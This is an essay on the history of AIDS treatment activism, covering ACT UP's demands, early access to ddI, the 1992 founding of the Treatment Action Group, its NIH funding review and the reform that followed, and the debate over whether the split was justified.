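ACT UP asked for a say in June 1989, at the Fifth International Conference on AIDS in Montréal. Its members pushed their way into the opening ceremony and handed out ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), the document that so surprised the ACTG's statistician, Susan Ellenberg. The Treatment and Data Committee had set out twelve principles for testing AIDS drugs. The first was that people with AIDS and their advocates must help to design and run the trials. In the version revised that September, ACT UP demanded full voting members on every body that made decisions about AIDS research, including:

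- the ACTG's Executive Committee
- the NIAID committee that chose which drugs to test
- the FDA advisory committees that dealt with AIDS treatments
- the institutional review board, which checks that research is ethical, at every site running an AIDS trial
- a national committee that was reviewing how the FDA approved drugs for cancer and AIDS
- a new committee to supervise the parallel track.

One of ACT UP's examples shows why it cared about such obscure committees. Doctors had no effective treatment for cryptosporidiosis, an infection that causes devastating diarrhoea in people with AIDS. ACT UP said that NIAID's drug selection committee, which met only three times a year, would not consider a promising drug called diclazuril because the researchers had not submitted enough copies of their proposal. A voting member with AIDS might have objected to this.

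The other principles included giving opportunistic infections the same priority as HIV and setting up a public register of trials. ACT UP estimated that only about 7,000 Americans, less than 0.5% of those with HIV, had ever joined an AIDS trial. It also named six drugs, including ddI, that it wanted patients to have immediately.

Staley recalled in POZ that everyone at an exclusive conference reception was talking about the document. He felt that activists had now earned the seat at the table they had demanded. He had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but Ellenberg's reaction suggests he was at least partly right.

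### Fauci and the parallel track

The first big concession after Montréal was the parallel track, which concerned access to drugs rather than votes. Activists had proposed it to NIAID officials and researchers in April 1988. As Jim Eigo described it, people who could not join a drug's phase 2 trials and had no reasonable alternative could take the drug while the trials continued.

The FDA already had a procedure for early access, the "treatment IND" (investigational new drug), and had issued new rules for it in 1987. These let a company give an unapproved drug to people with an immediately life-threatening illness who had no satisfactory alternative. In theory the FDA could allow this as soon as phase 1 ended. Activists complained that in practice it wanted nearly as much evidence as for full approval, so patients got the drug only a little earlier.

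Fauci opposed the parallel track at first. He believed that only controlled trials could show whether a drug worked, and that protecting them would help more people in the long run than early access would. Levi writes that conversations with ACT UP and Delaney changed his mind. If the parallel track admitted only people who could not join a trial, it would not have to take participants away from trials. He had also come to agree with Delaney that trials would run better without desperate participants. Fauci said he felt a moral obligation, too, to make promising drugs available earlier.

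He announced his support in San Francisco on 23 June 1989, saying he was responding to "constructive pressure" from AIDS groups (*Ease AIDS Drug Rules, Health Chief Urges*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). He said he was as committed to controlled trials as before, but that researchers had to be "creative and flexible" about patients who could not take part in them.

Fauci may also have had unstated reasons. Activists had been attacking him personally, and he and Young were competing for their support. He did not warn the FDA or his own superior, James Mason, the assistant secretary for health, who was reportedly angry. Young told a reporter that he had been pushing the idea "as much as Tony has". This rivalry helped the activists, since both men wanted credit for giving them what they asked for. Fauci's change of mind may still have been sincere. In Frontline's *Martin Delaney*, a 2004 interview,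 Delaney recalled that Fauci had heard him speak and then written to him, unprompted, to say that he had a point.

The announcement left the hardest work to the FDA, which would have to authorise any release. Mason endorsed the idea at a congressional hearing on 19 July. On 17 August, fifteen AIDS organisations presented a joint statement to the FDA's Anti-Infective Drugs Advisory Committee, which included it in its recommendations. They wanted the parallel track to cover people who:

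- had a condition with no standard treatment
- could not tolerate the standard treatment
- were getting worse despite the standard treatment
- needed other medicines that the trials did not allow
- lived too far from a trial
- were too sick to take part in one.

The organisations agreed on this list, but not on how much freedom patients should have. Some activists thought people should be able to take an experimental drug even if they were eligible for a trial. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian doctors' association, replied that patients could not choose sensibly between untested drugs because nobody had the information they would need. William Schultz of Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the parallel track but wanted some evidence that a drug worked before patients could get it. He suggested asking whether a proposed scheme would let through laetrile,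 an unapproved cancer drug that could presumably pass a safety test but had no evidence that it worked.

The government did not publish a proposed policy until 21 May 1990. By then, thousands of people were taking ddI under a separate arrangement that worked in much the same way.

### How patients got ddI

By the spring of 1989, ddI had become the first drug of its kind since AZT to pass phase 1. Early results suggested that it lacked some of AZT's worst side effects, although longer trials later found that it had others. Bristol-Myers, its developer, had no legal duty to release it before approval but was willing to discuss doing so.

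ACT UP began talks with the company and the FDA in June. The activists wanted anyone who understood the risks to be able to take ddI, while the company and the FDA wanted a much narrower release. In late July all three met in New York with NIH officials and doctors who treated AIDS patients. Such a meeting was very unusual for the FDA, which normally discussed an unapproved drug only with the company developing it. The participants agreed that people with no other options should have ddI, and spent the following weeks arguing about who those people were.

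Activists had long seen Ellen Cooper, who led the FDA's side, as an obstacle. Many thought the New York meeting made her more flexible because she heard doctors describe the decisions they faced. Cooper said she had always been open to advice and that the activists had become less confrontational. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that the meeting achieved something that protests outside her office had not.

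On 28 September 1989, the government announced three ways to get ddI:

| Route | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Three ACTG trials with 2,600 places, two comparing ddI with AZT and one comparing doses of ddI | People who met the trials' entry rules |
| Treatment IND | People who could not tolerate AZT |
| Open safety study | People who were getting worse despite taking AZT |

The treatment IND and the open safety study were only for people who did not qualify for a trial or could not reach one.

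The National Academies' *Drug Innovation and the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes how patients got early access to ddI. A patient's doctor called a Bristol-Myers hotline, and the company sent out information and enrolment forms the same day. Once the doctor returned the forms, the company's medical staff checked whether the patient was eligible. Within 72 hours they either shipped a month's supply or told the doctor why the patient did not qualify. The company sent the next month's supply only after it received the doctor's report on how the patient was doing on day 15. By 11 March 1990, the company had enrolled 7,545 patients.

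The company supplied ddI free. Its reports could reveal side effects but not whether ddI kept people alive, because there was no comparison group. In June 1990, ACT UP proposed a "middle track". Patients on early access would provide more data, for example on different doses, according to the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet.

Bristol-Myers had commercial reasons to cooperate. It got good publicity while ACT UP was attacking the makers of AZT over the drug's price, and doctors across the country learned to use its own drug before it was on sale. Levi adds that the FDA would have found it hard to reject a drug it had asked the company to give away, unless the results were very bad. But the programme was expensive, and a company spokesman said the work had delayed the approval of two antibiotics. A spokesman for Genentech, a biotechnology company, warned that most small firms would struggle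 to run a similar programme. If companies came to expect such demands, some might decide not to develop AIDS drugs.

### The effect on the ddI trials

Many researchers expected early access to leave the trials without participants, because someone who joined a trial comparing ddI with AZT might be given AZT, while someone on early access was certain to get ddI. The ACTG was already under attack for enrolling too few people. Fauci had not consulted its researchers before his speech, and some said he was undermining good science.

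They had other objections too. Robert Schooley of Massachusetts General Hospital warned that phase 1 trials could miss dangerous side effects, which he said had happened with several AIDS drugs. Newton Hyslop, who ran a trial unit in Louisiana, worried that the people left in the trials would no longer represent patients as a whole. Larry Corey, who chaired the ACTG's executive committee, gave the idea lukewarm support but argued that good trials did more for access in the end, because they showed doctors which drugs to use. In November 1989, Donald Abrams told the *New York Times* that the decision was "a matter of acquiescing to political pressure".

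Enrolment did fall, though not immediately. In June 1990, Thomas Merigan told a NIAID advisory committee that enrolment in the three ddI trials had fallen from 40 to 60 patients a week to 11, according to Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*. By then, more than 9,000 people had received ddI through early access and about 1,000 through trials. If the trials still had about 1,600 places to fill, they would have needed almost three years at 11 patients a week, compared with seven or eight months at 50.

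Daniel Hoth, who directed NIAID's AIDS programme, was not convinced that early access was to blame. He said that in their first six months the ddI trials had enrolled people at least as fast as any previous AIDS trials. This is a good argument, because several thousand people were probably already getting ddI through early access when the trials opened, so if early access was drawing people away, enrolment should have suffered from the start. Hoth suggested that fewer people now wanted an alternative to AZT, because new studies had found that a lower dose worked as well and had almost no side effects.

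Stephen Carter, who ran the ddI research at Bristol-Myers, blamed the press for the decline in trial enrolment. In March 1990, newspapers reported that people on early access were dying at a much higher rate than people in the trials, and a Harvard faculty member called the death rates "a disgrace". The comparison was misleading because people on early access had been much sicker to begin with. Carter said in Pink Sheet's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment* that the decline had accelerated after one of these articles. But he also suspected that early access had contributed to it, and warned that other companies would not copy the programme if it delayed ddI's approval.

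Part of the problem was an unintended delay in starting the trials. Early access began several weeks before the trials, which Fauci said were ready to start but did not have the drug. "That is not a parallel track, that's a head start," he told the committee. Merigan thought early access was a good policy but that it should wait until the trials had filled.

Most of the 9,000 people on early access should have been ineligible for the trials, so the trials did not lose 9,000 potential participants. Bristol-Myers said its records showed they met the rules for early access. But the company was checking its own programme, and Levi criticises the government for not setting up an independent evaluation. Early access may have done more harm to trials of other drugs. Merigan said a trial of ddC, a related drug, had recruited only three of the 300 people it needed. Someone already taking ddI may have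 seen little reason to give it up for a chance of getting something else.

Early access may have slowed enrollment in the ddI trials, but it did not stop it. Opponents of early access were right to worry about this, but nobody collected the data needed to tell how much of the fall in enrollment it caused.

### Votes on the ACTG's committees

Early access gave activists some influence over who could take a drug, but not over which drugs the NIH tested. They attended their first ACTG meeting in November 1989, at the height of the argument over ddI. Harrington (1993) recalls in *The Crisis in AIDS Research* that the researchers did not welcome them warmly.

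Some of the resistance came from a general belief that outsiders should not direct science. The NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, acknowledged in 1989 that this was no longer realistic. Epstein quotes him as saying that science had left its period of "splendid isolation" and that AIDS had politicised research. Career officials at the FDA doubted the activists' judgement and feared a "drug of the month" mentality. The activists had been right about AZT and inhaled pentamidine, and the officials thought they might now demand early access to anything that looked promising, even though many popular drugs had failed in trials.

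Fauci's practical reason for letting activists in was that they had a good sense of what patients would tolerate in a trial. NIAID had also begun to meet another of their demands in October 1989, when it set up a second network, the Community Programs for Clinical Research on AIDS, with 18 sites that ran trials through private doctors, community clinics and inner-city hospitals. Activists had argued that many useful trials did not need a university laboratory, and that trials elsewhere could reach the groups that the ACTG was missing.

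On 21 May 1990, ACT UP demonstrated at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The protesters wanted more research on opportunistic infections, more women and people of colour in trials, and a say in the ACTG's decisions. The government published its proposed parallel track policy on the same day. Activists had largely won the argument that patients should get promising drugs early, and were now pressing the NIH about what it studied.

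Harrington says it took "many months of struggle" after the first meeting for activists and people with HIV to get a vote on each of the ACTG's committees. The network also opened many of its sessions to observers from the community. The demonstration was probably only part of the reason for these changes. Harrington served on the opportunistic infections committee in 1990 and 1991, and he credits pressure from activists and Congress for the extra money it received.

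People sometimes talk about activists' "seats at the FDA and NIH" as if they were all alike, but their powers varied a good deal:

| Body | What it did | Activists' role | Could they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG committees, including those on opportunistic infections, cancer and immunology | Planned publicly funded trials | Representatives from the Community Constituency Group | Yes |
| Open ACTG sessions | Discussed research | Observers | No |
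| Parallel track working group, announced in August 1989 | Drafted guidelines for early access | Members, with officials, researchers, doctors and drug companies | The group could only propose rules |
| FDA's Anti-Infective Drugs Advisory Committee | Advised the FDA | Presented proposals in August 1989 | No |

ACT UP was still demanding votes on the FDA's advisory committees in September 1989. The evidence that activists had votes by the time of the split is much stronger for the ACTG than for those committees.

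It is also unclear who chose the Community Constituency Group's first members. According to the ACTG's *Global Community Advisory Board*, local boards now pick the members of the network's community board for two-year terms, but the process may have been different in 1990. The activists who negotiated over ddI were not chosen through any such process. Levi writes that they won their place through "force of intelligence and personality". They belonged to organisations but took part largely as individuals. Officials wrongly assumed that the activists answered to an organisation as officials answered to their employers.

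Activists could not win a decision with just a vote on a committee full of researchers, so they still had to persuade the other members. Harrington thought this worked well on the opportunistic infections committee, where debate was "full and frank". He also credits Jesse Dobson, the group's representative on the immunology committee, with spurring it into action. But activists' votes gave them less control over the ACTG's budget. At the end of 1993, Harrington complained that the Executive Committee had reportedly already approved enough trials to use up all of the next year's resources, leaving no money for new ideas.

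Some activists were uncomfortable negotiating with people they had protested against. One activist who worked on the ddI rules wondered whether officials were accepting his suggestions because they were good policy or because they suited his own medical needs. Activists who had stayed outside the talks soon began to question some of the rules, and the people who had agreed to them.

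## The case for leaving ACT UP

By the summer of 1991, some of the activists with the best access to researchers wanted to get away from ACT UP. Peter Staley was one of them. In Treatment Action Group's *Putting TAG on the Map*, a 2002 interview, he said that infighting and personal attacks had worn him down and that he had "started looking for a way out".

ACT UP's loose structure gave Staley a way to prepare to leave. Members often formed affinity groups, so in July 1991 he registered a new one called Treatment Action Guerrillas. Unlike other affinity groups, which used ACT UP's bank account, it had its own account and a board of directors, probably Staley, Derek Link and Garance Franke-Ruta. Staley set the group up quietly, but he told potential recruits from the start that it would let them leave ACT UP together. Sean Strub, who took part in the group's first protest, also writes in HuffPost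 that Staley was planning a new organisation that summer.

They left in January 1992 and became the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's timeline dates the split to 22 January, the day Newsday introduced the new group in an article headlined "AIDS Hit Squad Seeks More Than Attention". Prospect and *Marked Man* (Kurth, 1998) date it to 1991, probably because the Guerrillas already existed by then.

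Accounts also differ on how many people left. *Homing in on Basic Research* (Harrington, 2002) puts the number at a dozen, while Walsh and Harrington, looking back after thirty years, put it at twenty. The Treatment Action Group names 17 founders on its website but does not claim that the list is complete. Perhaps a dozen left together and others joined soon afterwards. Some kept their ties with ACT UP. Bob Rafsky, one of the founders, still belonged to both groups in February.

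Anyone could join ACT UP, but people joined TAG by invitation. Kurth called TAG "self-appointed". ACT UP worked on housing, prevention and discrimination as well as drugs, while TAG concentrated on research, drug development and access to medical care.

TAG could spend its money without first getting approval at a Monday meeting, but at first it had little. Staley recalled in POZ that the Guerrillas paid for their first protest with $3,000 in cash that the music executive David Geffen handed him on a beach. Years later, the MacArthur Foundation awarded one of its $246,000 "genius" grants to Harrington and his group. Blanchard reports in *A genius for activism* that Harrington was still using his living room as an office.

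### The argument from focus and urgency

Harrington's main reason for leaving was that infighting kept treatment activists from concentrating on treatment, and they had little time to lose. He puts American deaths from AIDS in 1992 at 41,623, or about 800 a week. Many of TAG's founders had HIV themselves. Scott Slutsky, a TAG member, died in May, four months after the split, and Rafsky died the next year. In November 1992, Harrington and others, most of whom expected to die of AIDS before long, carried the body of Mark Fisher, an ACT UP member, through Manhattan to President Bush's campaign office.

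Time mattered even more than the activists knew. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, and Prospect reports that nearly all the ACT UP activists who lived to see them were still alive two decades later. If more focused work could have brought these drugs even a few months sooner, it would have saved thousands of people.

ACT UP's meetings took up a lot of that time. Someone who stayed to the end every week could have spent about 200 hours a year there, on top of any committee work. The meetings were also a poor way to make technical decisions. If the Treatment and Data Committee had spent months working out which patients should get ddI outside a trial, it would still have had to explain its reasoning to several hundred people, and a different crowd could have reopened the question a week later. So officials could not have been sure that any agreement would last. A small group whose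 members had all done the reading could settle its position once.

This argument fits what we know of how ACT UP worked, but there is little direct evidence for it. In their 2002 recollections, Staley and Harrington complain about infighting in general, but neither describes members at a meeting overturning a technical decision. The closest thing to an example came just after the split, on 24 February 1992, when ACT UP debated whether Staley was colluding with drug companies by asking them to pay for trials run in the community. Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, gave $1 million to AIDS trials that summer. ACT UP's members had reason to worry about taking money from a company they had spent years attacking, but if Staley had needed their permission, the trials might have been delayed.

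The work was also becoming harder. Activists had won faster approval and earlier access, but the drugs were disappointing. Harrington estimated that AZT and ddI gave patients another year or two at most. In June 1992 the FDA approved a third drug, ddC, because it slightly and temporarily raised CD4 counts, without evidence that it kept people healthier or alive for longer. Some activists began to doubt that quicker access to such drugs was worth fighting for. Harrington concluded that they needed to influence basic research, which meant learning much more immunology. That was a strong reason to specialise, and he later told POZ that his generation of activists had "split off and specialized."

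However, the Treatment and Data Committee had done its best-known work inside ACT UP. It wrote the Montréal agenda, negotiated over ddI and won votes on the ACTG's committees while answering to ACT UP's general membership. Technical work was clearly possible there in 1989 and 1990, so the case for leaving depends on whether conditions had worsened by late 1991, as more members died and the rest argued more.

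Harrington became harsher about ACT UP over time. *AIDS Activism as Religious Cult*, a lecture from the mid-1990s, sums up his view of the movement as "messianic utopianism". But some of those who left had regrets. Staley later said he wished they had been able to keep the organisation together. Sarah Schulman, a writer and former ACT UP member who interviewed many of the activists, told INTO that Harrington and David Barr, another treatment activist, felt they had been too arrogant. They could regret how they treated people and still think they were right to leave. Their critics within ACT UP had more serious complaints, including that a group which chose its own members could not speak for everyone with AIDS.

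### TAG's protests after the split

TAG began with a protest. On 27 January 1992, five days after the Newsday article, eight members chained themselves to trucks at the entrance to Astra Pharmaceuticals in Westborough, Massachusetts, to protest against the price of foscarnet, a drug for the blinding infection CMV. Staley had been working with someone from Greenpeace who knew how to use pipes to lock protesters underneath a truck. *60 Minutes* covered the protest the following week. Prospect's description of TAG's members putting on ties and going to work with researchers leaves this beginning out.

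TAG also protested against two other drug companies that year. Hoffmann-La Roche had refused to provide expanded access to ddC, and Dai-Ichi was slow to develop a treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma. In September 1991, before the split, seven of the Guerrillas had put a giant inflatable condom over the Virginia house of Jesse Helms, a senator whom AIDS activists considered their worst enemy. TAG's mission statement in 1992 still included civil disobedience "when necessary".

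The Astra protest changed some members' minds about how often protests were necessary. Staley recalled that many of them decided they were finished with civil disobedience while the police were pulling them out from under the trucks. Protests still got on television, but he thought viewers just saw "another AIDS demonstration" and learned nothing about the issue. He discusses the Astra protest's publicity but does not claim that the company cut its price. By then, activists could get meetings with almost anyone they wanted to see. TAG's members had still believed in protests when they left ACT UP, but during 1992 they came to think protests had stopped working, so TAG became mainly an insider group.

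### What the 1992 review of the NIH found

TAG's biggest project that year was a review of all the AIDS research the NIH paid for. The ACTG, where activists had votes, made up only about an eighth of the NIH's AIDS programme, and it could test a cure only after someone had discovered one. On 25 February, Harrington, Link and Gregg Gonsalves, another founder, met the deputy director of the Office of AIDS Research, which was supposed to coordinate AIDS research across the NIH. The office's staff gave them much of the material they needed.

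For *AIDS Research at the NIH*, Gonsalves and Harrington (1992) reviewed the 1991 fiscal year, the latest with complete figures. They read summaries of 2,625 grants and contracts awarded to outside researchers, and of hundreds of projects in the NIH's own laboratories. They also received a 750-page list of awards from a different database. The list did not match the summaries, so they checked one against the other by hand. They also read budget requests, progress reports and two drafts of a long-term plan.

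They presented the review in July at the International AIDS Conference in Amsterdam, and the New York Times covered it on the front page. Larry Kramer, whose speech had led to the founding of ACT UP, wrote the foreword.

The NIH spent about $800 million on AIDS in 1991, nearly 10% of its budget, through 18 institutes, centres and divisions. NIAID spent 53% of this and the National Cancer Institute 20%. Each body ran its own AIDS programme, and nobody could make them work together. Anthony Fauci directed the Office of AIDS Research as well as NIAID, but he had little say over AIDS money outside NIAID. The National Library of Medicine and the centre for nursing research refused to follow his office's suggestions about how much to spend.

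This led to overlaps and gaps. Six institutes paid for clinical trials, but their research networks had little or no contact with one another. For example, the National Cancer Institute had a network studying AIDS-related lymphoma and the ACTG had its own committee on cancer, but the two had no joint plan. Dementia and wasting, a dangerous loss of weight, got little attention. The NIH had no system for tracking how long people in its trials survived. Five years after the FDA approved AZT, Gonsalves and Harrington wrote that nobody knew for sure whether it prolonged life.

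Gonsalves and Harrington worried most about the neglect of basic research on how HIV causes disease. Researchers had learned a lot about the structure of the virus but still did not know how it destroyed the immune system. Laboratory research received about 26% of the money, compared with 42% for developing and testing drugs. They wanted the NIH to set up a task force of immunologists, including some from outside AIDS research, to list the unanswered questions each year and find people to work on them.

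They also showed how little new money was available, by following the request for AIDS research in fiscal year 1993 through the government:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requested by the institutes' directors | $1,329 million |
| After cuts by Fauci | $1,195 million |
| After cuts by the assistant secretary for health | $1,010 million |
| After cuts by the Department of Health and Human Services | $893 million |
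| Requested by President Bush | $873 million |

The last figure was 3.8% more than the year before, but the government expected research costs to rise by 5.1%. Congress added to the problem by ordering new programmes without paying for them. In 1990 it set aside $40 million for research on children with AIDS, and the money came out of the ACTG's trials for adults.

Gonsalves and Harrington asked for the NIH's entire budget to double, so that AIDS researchers would not take money from people with other diseases. They also wanted AIDS research to have its own line in the federal budget, and the Office of AIDS Research to be able to move AIDS money between institutes. They argued that once the office had this power, its director should no longer run an institute, because it would be unfair for the head of one institute to take money from the others.

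They called the review preliminary and incomplete, and noted that any funded project looks good on paper. They also admitted that activists had learned about clinical trials from experience, but that most had no such experience in laboratory science. Epstein later had the same doubt about their expertise. The activists could still see, without being immunologists, that two networks never communicated with each other. The review is more convincing on how the NIH organised its research than on which science it should have funded.

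Others had asked for better planning before TAG did. In 1989 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had agreed to review the NIH's AIDS programme at the NIH's request, and both the Institute and Congress had since pressed for an overall plan. The NIH responded with a draft that Gonsalves and Harrington considered a list of existing work with no priorities. They added a close review of each institute's programmes and proposed changes specific enough for Congress to write into law.

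### How the proposals became law

On 10 September 1992, TAG's members discussed their proposals with Bernadine Healy, the NIH's director, and the directors of its institutes. The institute directors were generally opposed. Harrington says they did not want anyone to evaluate or oversee them. He was arguing against them, so he may have been a little unfair, but they clearly had something to lose. A director who controlled an AIDS budget would have to answer to an office that could give part of that budget to a rival. Fauci would have to give up one of his two posts. The directors could also have objected on principle that scientists close to the work would spend the money better than a central planner.

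TAG was lucky with its timing. Bill Clinton won the presidential election in November, and Congress was about to renew the law that governs the NIH, so supporters could add the proposals to an existing bill. TAG's members met an aide to Congressman Henry Waxman on 20 November and one of Senator Edward Kennedy's staff on 7 December. Staley recalled that the legislators "basically copied verbatim" what TAG had recommended. Fauci fought the proposals hard and got Republicans on his side, but they were in the minority. Clinton signed the NIH Revitalization Act in June 1993.

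The Act made the Office of AIDS Research responsible for planning, coordinating and evaluating all AIDS research at the NIH, and gave it authority over how the institutes divided the AIDS budget. Fauci gave up the office and stayed at NIAID. TAG did not get an immediate doubling of the NIH's budget.

Few people in Congress had heard of TAG, so it worked with better-known organisations, including Gay Men's Health Crisis, the AIDS Action Council and amfAR, a foundation that pays for AIDS research. They met every week at first, in amfAR's boardroom. Staley said that ACT UP had tended to act alone and had largely ignored Congress, and that TAG became welcome there once it had "shed the bad boy image".

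This is the best evidence that leaving helped. The Treatment and Data Committee could probably have written the review without leaving ACT UP, but it would have struggled to negotiate a bill alongside more cautious organisations if a large open meeting had to approve each compromise. Clinton's victory and sympathetic staff in Congress also mattered, and Staley credits both.

### Whether the reform helped patients

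Harrington points out that the NIH's spending on AIDS tripled in ten years, from $800 million to $2.4 billion. However, the NIH's total budget grew almost as fast, so AIDS research stayed at about a tenth of it. TAG had asked for the whole budget to grow, but so had people campaigning about many other diseases.

In 1996 a panel of outside scientists, chaired by Arnold Levine of Princeton University, finished evaluating the NIH's AIDS programme. It recommended reorganising the programme, strengthening the best parts and closing inadequate ones. Gonsalves and Harrington had said nobody was doing this kind of detailed assessment, so in that respect the reform worked. But the recommendations suggest that much of what the two activists had complained about still needed fixing nearly three years after the Act. The panel did the evaluation for the Office of AIDS Research, so it was not a neutral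 judge of whether creating the office had been a good idea.

The reform probably contributed little to the drugs that brought deaths down in 1996. TAG claims on its website that its early activism led to the discovery that combinations of drugs could suppress HIV. The protease inhibitors that made this possible were in development well before Clinton signed the Act. Abbott had received NIH money for its research on them in 1991 but then chose to continue without it, and Hoffmann-La Roche was already testing saquinavir in 1992. TAG may have influenced how companies tested these drugs, but that did not depend on reorganising the NIH. Basic research usually takes many years to produce a treatment, so any benefit from the reform would have come later and be hard to trace.

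### The Office of AIDS Research in 2025 and 2026

The office still exists, and it oversees much more money than it did in 1993. According to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026), the NIH had about $3.29 billion for HIV research in fiscal year 2025 and the same amount in 2026, which is a small cut after inflation. According to the NIH Office of AIDS Research, President Trump's administration had requested only $1.91 billion for 2026. For 2027 it has requested $2.69 billion, about 18% less than the 2026 funding, and more than four-fifths of the reduction would come from NIAID's funding.

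The request would also change what the money is for:

| Purpose | 2025 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting existing treatment and prevention to more people | $258 million | $460 million |
| Fundamental research | $1,154 million | $930 million |
| Developing and testing treatments, prevention and cures | $1,424 million | $884 million |
| Training and facilities | $452 million | $416 million |

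On 2 October 2026, the office published a plan for HIV research up to 2030 with similar priorities. In *New US HIV research plan*, Collins (2026), of the treatment information group HIV i-Base, criticises it for moving away from basic and clinical science. Collins also objects that officials reviewed the recommendations "for alignment with administration priorities". There is a reasonable argument for spending more on getting drugs to patients, since the plan reports that 43 of every 100 Americans with HIV do not have the virus under control. But the cuts to other research may be hard to reverse. Within days of the plan's release, the heads of the four major US networks for HIV trials had been told not to start any study that would still be running in November 2027, when their current funding ends.

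Gonsalves and Harrington had wanted a strong central office because they expected it to put more money into basic research. An administration with other priorities can use the same office to cut that funding. Eighteen institutes with separate AIDS budgets were hard to coordinate in 1992, but they might also have been harder to redirect all at once.

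## The case against leaving ACT UP

Many who stayed in ACT UP thought the founders of TAG had let them down. Maxine Wolfe, an organiser whose politics went back to the feminism of the 1960s, accused them of serving themselves, and members of the Women's Caucus and the caucuses for people of colour agreed with at least some of what she said. These critics said the treatment activists negotiated with officials without answering to anyone, pursued drugs for people who already had doctors and insurance, and separated medicine from politics.

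Much of the evidence comes from Sarah Schulman's *Let the Record Show*, a history of ACT UP that draws on 188 interviews (Schindler, review, *Democracy, Politics, and Privilege in the War on AIDS*, Schneps Media, 2021). Schulman understood why the treatment activists' "feeling of superiority and disrespect" annoyed people, but she writes of the split, "I never took a side." She told Pobric that she had given people plenty of room to say things she might not agree with (*Sarah Schulman with Pac Pobric*, 2021). Her book contains some of the best arguments for both sides.

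### Whom the negotiators answered to

By 1990, men from ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee were meeting NIAID officials regularly, while women from ACT UP struggled to get an appointment. Wolfe, quoted by Epstein, recalled that the women had to hold a sit-in at Daniel Hoth's office, phone constantly and threaten another sit-in to get a single meeting. They wanted NIAID to study how HIV affected women, which was as much a research question as anything the men were discussing.

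The two groups clashed over the Sixth International Conference on AIDS, held in San Francisco in June 1990. Some women wanted to protest at a session for all attendees. According to Schneps Media's review, David Barr and Mark Harrington urged ACT UP to stop the protest because they wanted researchers to keep talking to activists, and the members voted to stop it. The women answered that the research under discussion was "not valid science" because it left women out.

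The vote may not have had much effect. Schulman told Szalavitz in *What the Incredible Achievements of ACT UP Can Teach Activists Today* that ACT UP had "no mechanism for stopping people from doing things". Wolfe also remembered confronting Hoth in front of 5,000 of his colleagues at the same conference.

This episode only partly supports the charge that the negotiators answered to nobody. Barr and Harrington had put their case to the members and won, which is how ACT UP was supposed to work. But most of those members were men, so a majority vote could make the negotiators accountable to ACT UP but not to women with HIV.

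The women pressured NIAID into holding a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. As it ended, Risa Denenberg and two other women from ACT UP ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee in the hotel lobby. The men were on their way to a social event with the officials the women had spent the conference fighting.

The men saw such occasions as part of the work. Harrington recalled that before the demonstration at the NIH in May 1990, Peter Staley suggested having dinner with Anthony Fauci to warn him about it and make clear that they could still discuss their differences. But few members got such invitations. *AIDS Activism, Communities and Disagreements* (Elbaz 1997), which draws on three years of observing ACT UP's meetings and interviews with 25 members, reports that officials' personal invitations to the treatment activists angered many other members.

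After the December conference, members of ACT UP's women's committee proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings with government officials. Elbaz describes a narrower demand, covering only officials who had refused to include more women in trials and to design research specifically for them. The difference may have been small in practice, since the treatment activists dealt with many of the same officials. Elbaz does not record a vote on the proposal, but he says some of the men kept having dinner with officials.

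The idea made some sense, because if officials valued their meetings with the men, they might have agreed to see the women to get those meetings back. But the treatment activists had only just won seats on the ACTG's committees, and Harrington could not believe that part of ACT UP now wanted them to leave the seats empty. Six months was also a long time for someone who expected to live for a year or two. In a 1992 letter to ACT UP, Harrington complained that people without HIV were telling people who had it "how to work to save our own lives".

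Members who never wanted to meet Fauci still had reason to worry about accountability, because they could not judge an agreement they did not understand. Epstein takes from Elbaz a distinction, among activists without scientific credentials, between "lay experts," who had learned the science, and "lay lay" activists, who had not. The Treatment and Data Committee itself included both groups. One member remembered a meeting in about 1990 at which the leaders talked to each other in acronyms and complained that they needed help, while 20 or 30 people sat at the back, mostly in silence.

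The same thing happened nationally in the Community Constituency Group. Barr called it "a great experiment" but said its members were at very different stages of learning. Someone who had AIDS and had never seen a clinical trial might be sitting next to Harrington or Martin Delaney. The experienced activists told the newcomers to catch up and controlled what the group discussed. When Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist, tried to raise alternative treatments at one meeting, a prominent treatment activist told him to leave the room. Heyman did not mind activists being inside the system, but he felt they were now keeping other people out.

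The lay experts had made some effort to teach everyone else, and even after the split they wrote articles for the gay press. But readers could not vote against what the experts had agreed to, as people at ACT UP's Monday meetings could. TAG chose its own members, and one member told Elbaz, "We do not allow saboteurs or hot heads."

Barr replied that ACT UP had been running a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room, and that "you can only do it for so long". He also thought long fights at meetings were taking time away from work that was succeeding. These reasons explain why the treatment activists wanted to leave, but not who would correct them if they made a bad deal after leaving. The members at ACT UP's meetings had been an imperfect check, since people with AIDS had not elected them either, but TAG did not replace that check with a better one.

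### Who could use the new drugs

About a third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance, according to Schneps Media's review. Even after the FDA approved a drug, they had to find someone to prescribe it and a way to pay for it. Elbaz heard a member say, "The white boys are going to find a cure. So what?" The speaker doubted that people of colour would be able to afford it.

Moisés Agosto-Rosario, who had moved to New York from Puerto Rico, looked up to the leaders of the Treatment and Data Committee. But he noticed that they could get promising treatments before other people, and concluded that they had little interest in getting care to poorer communities. Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, who also worried about access to health care, received an invitation to join TAG and found the atmosphere "unfriendly".

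Activists from other cities had similar complaints. At a conference just before a meeting of the Community Constituency Group, some of them described the committee's agenda as a "white male" approach, because it concentrated on developing drugs and ignored how people would pay for health care. The treatment activists replied that the group existed to advise the ACTG on trials, and the ACTG did indeed have no power over health insurance. But many of the activists of colour had waited a long time for a chance to put their concerns to government officials and scientists, and they did not want to use it to discuss trial design.

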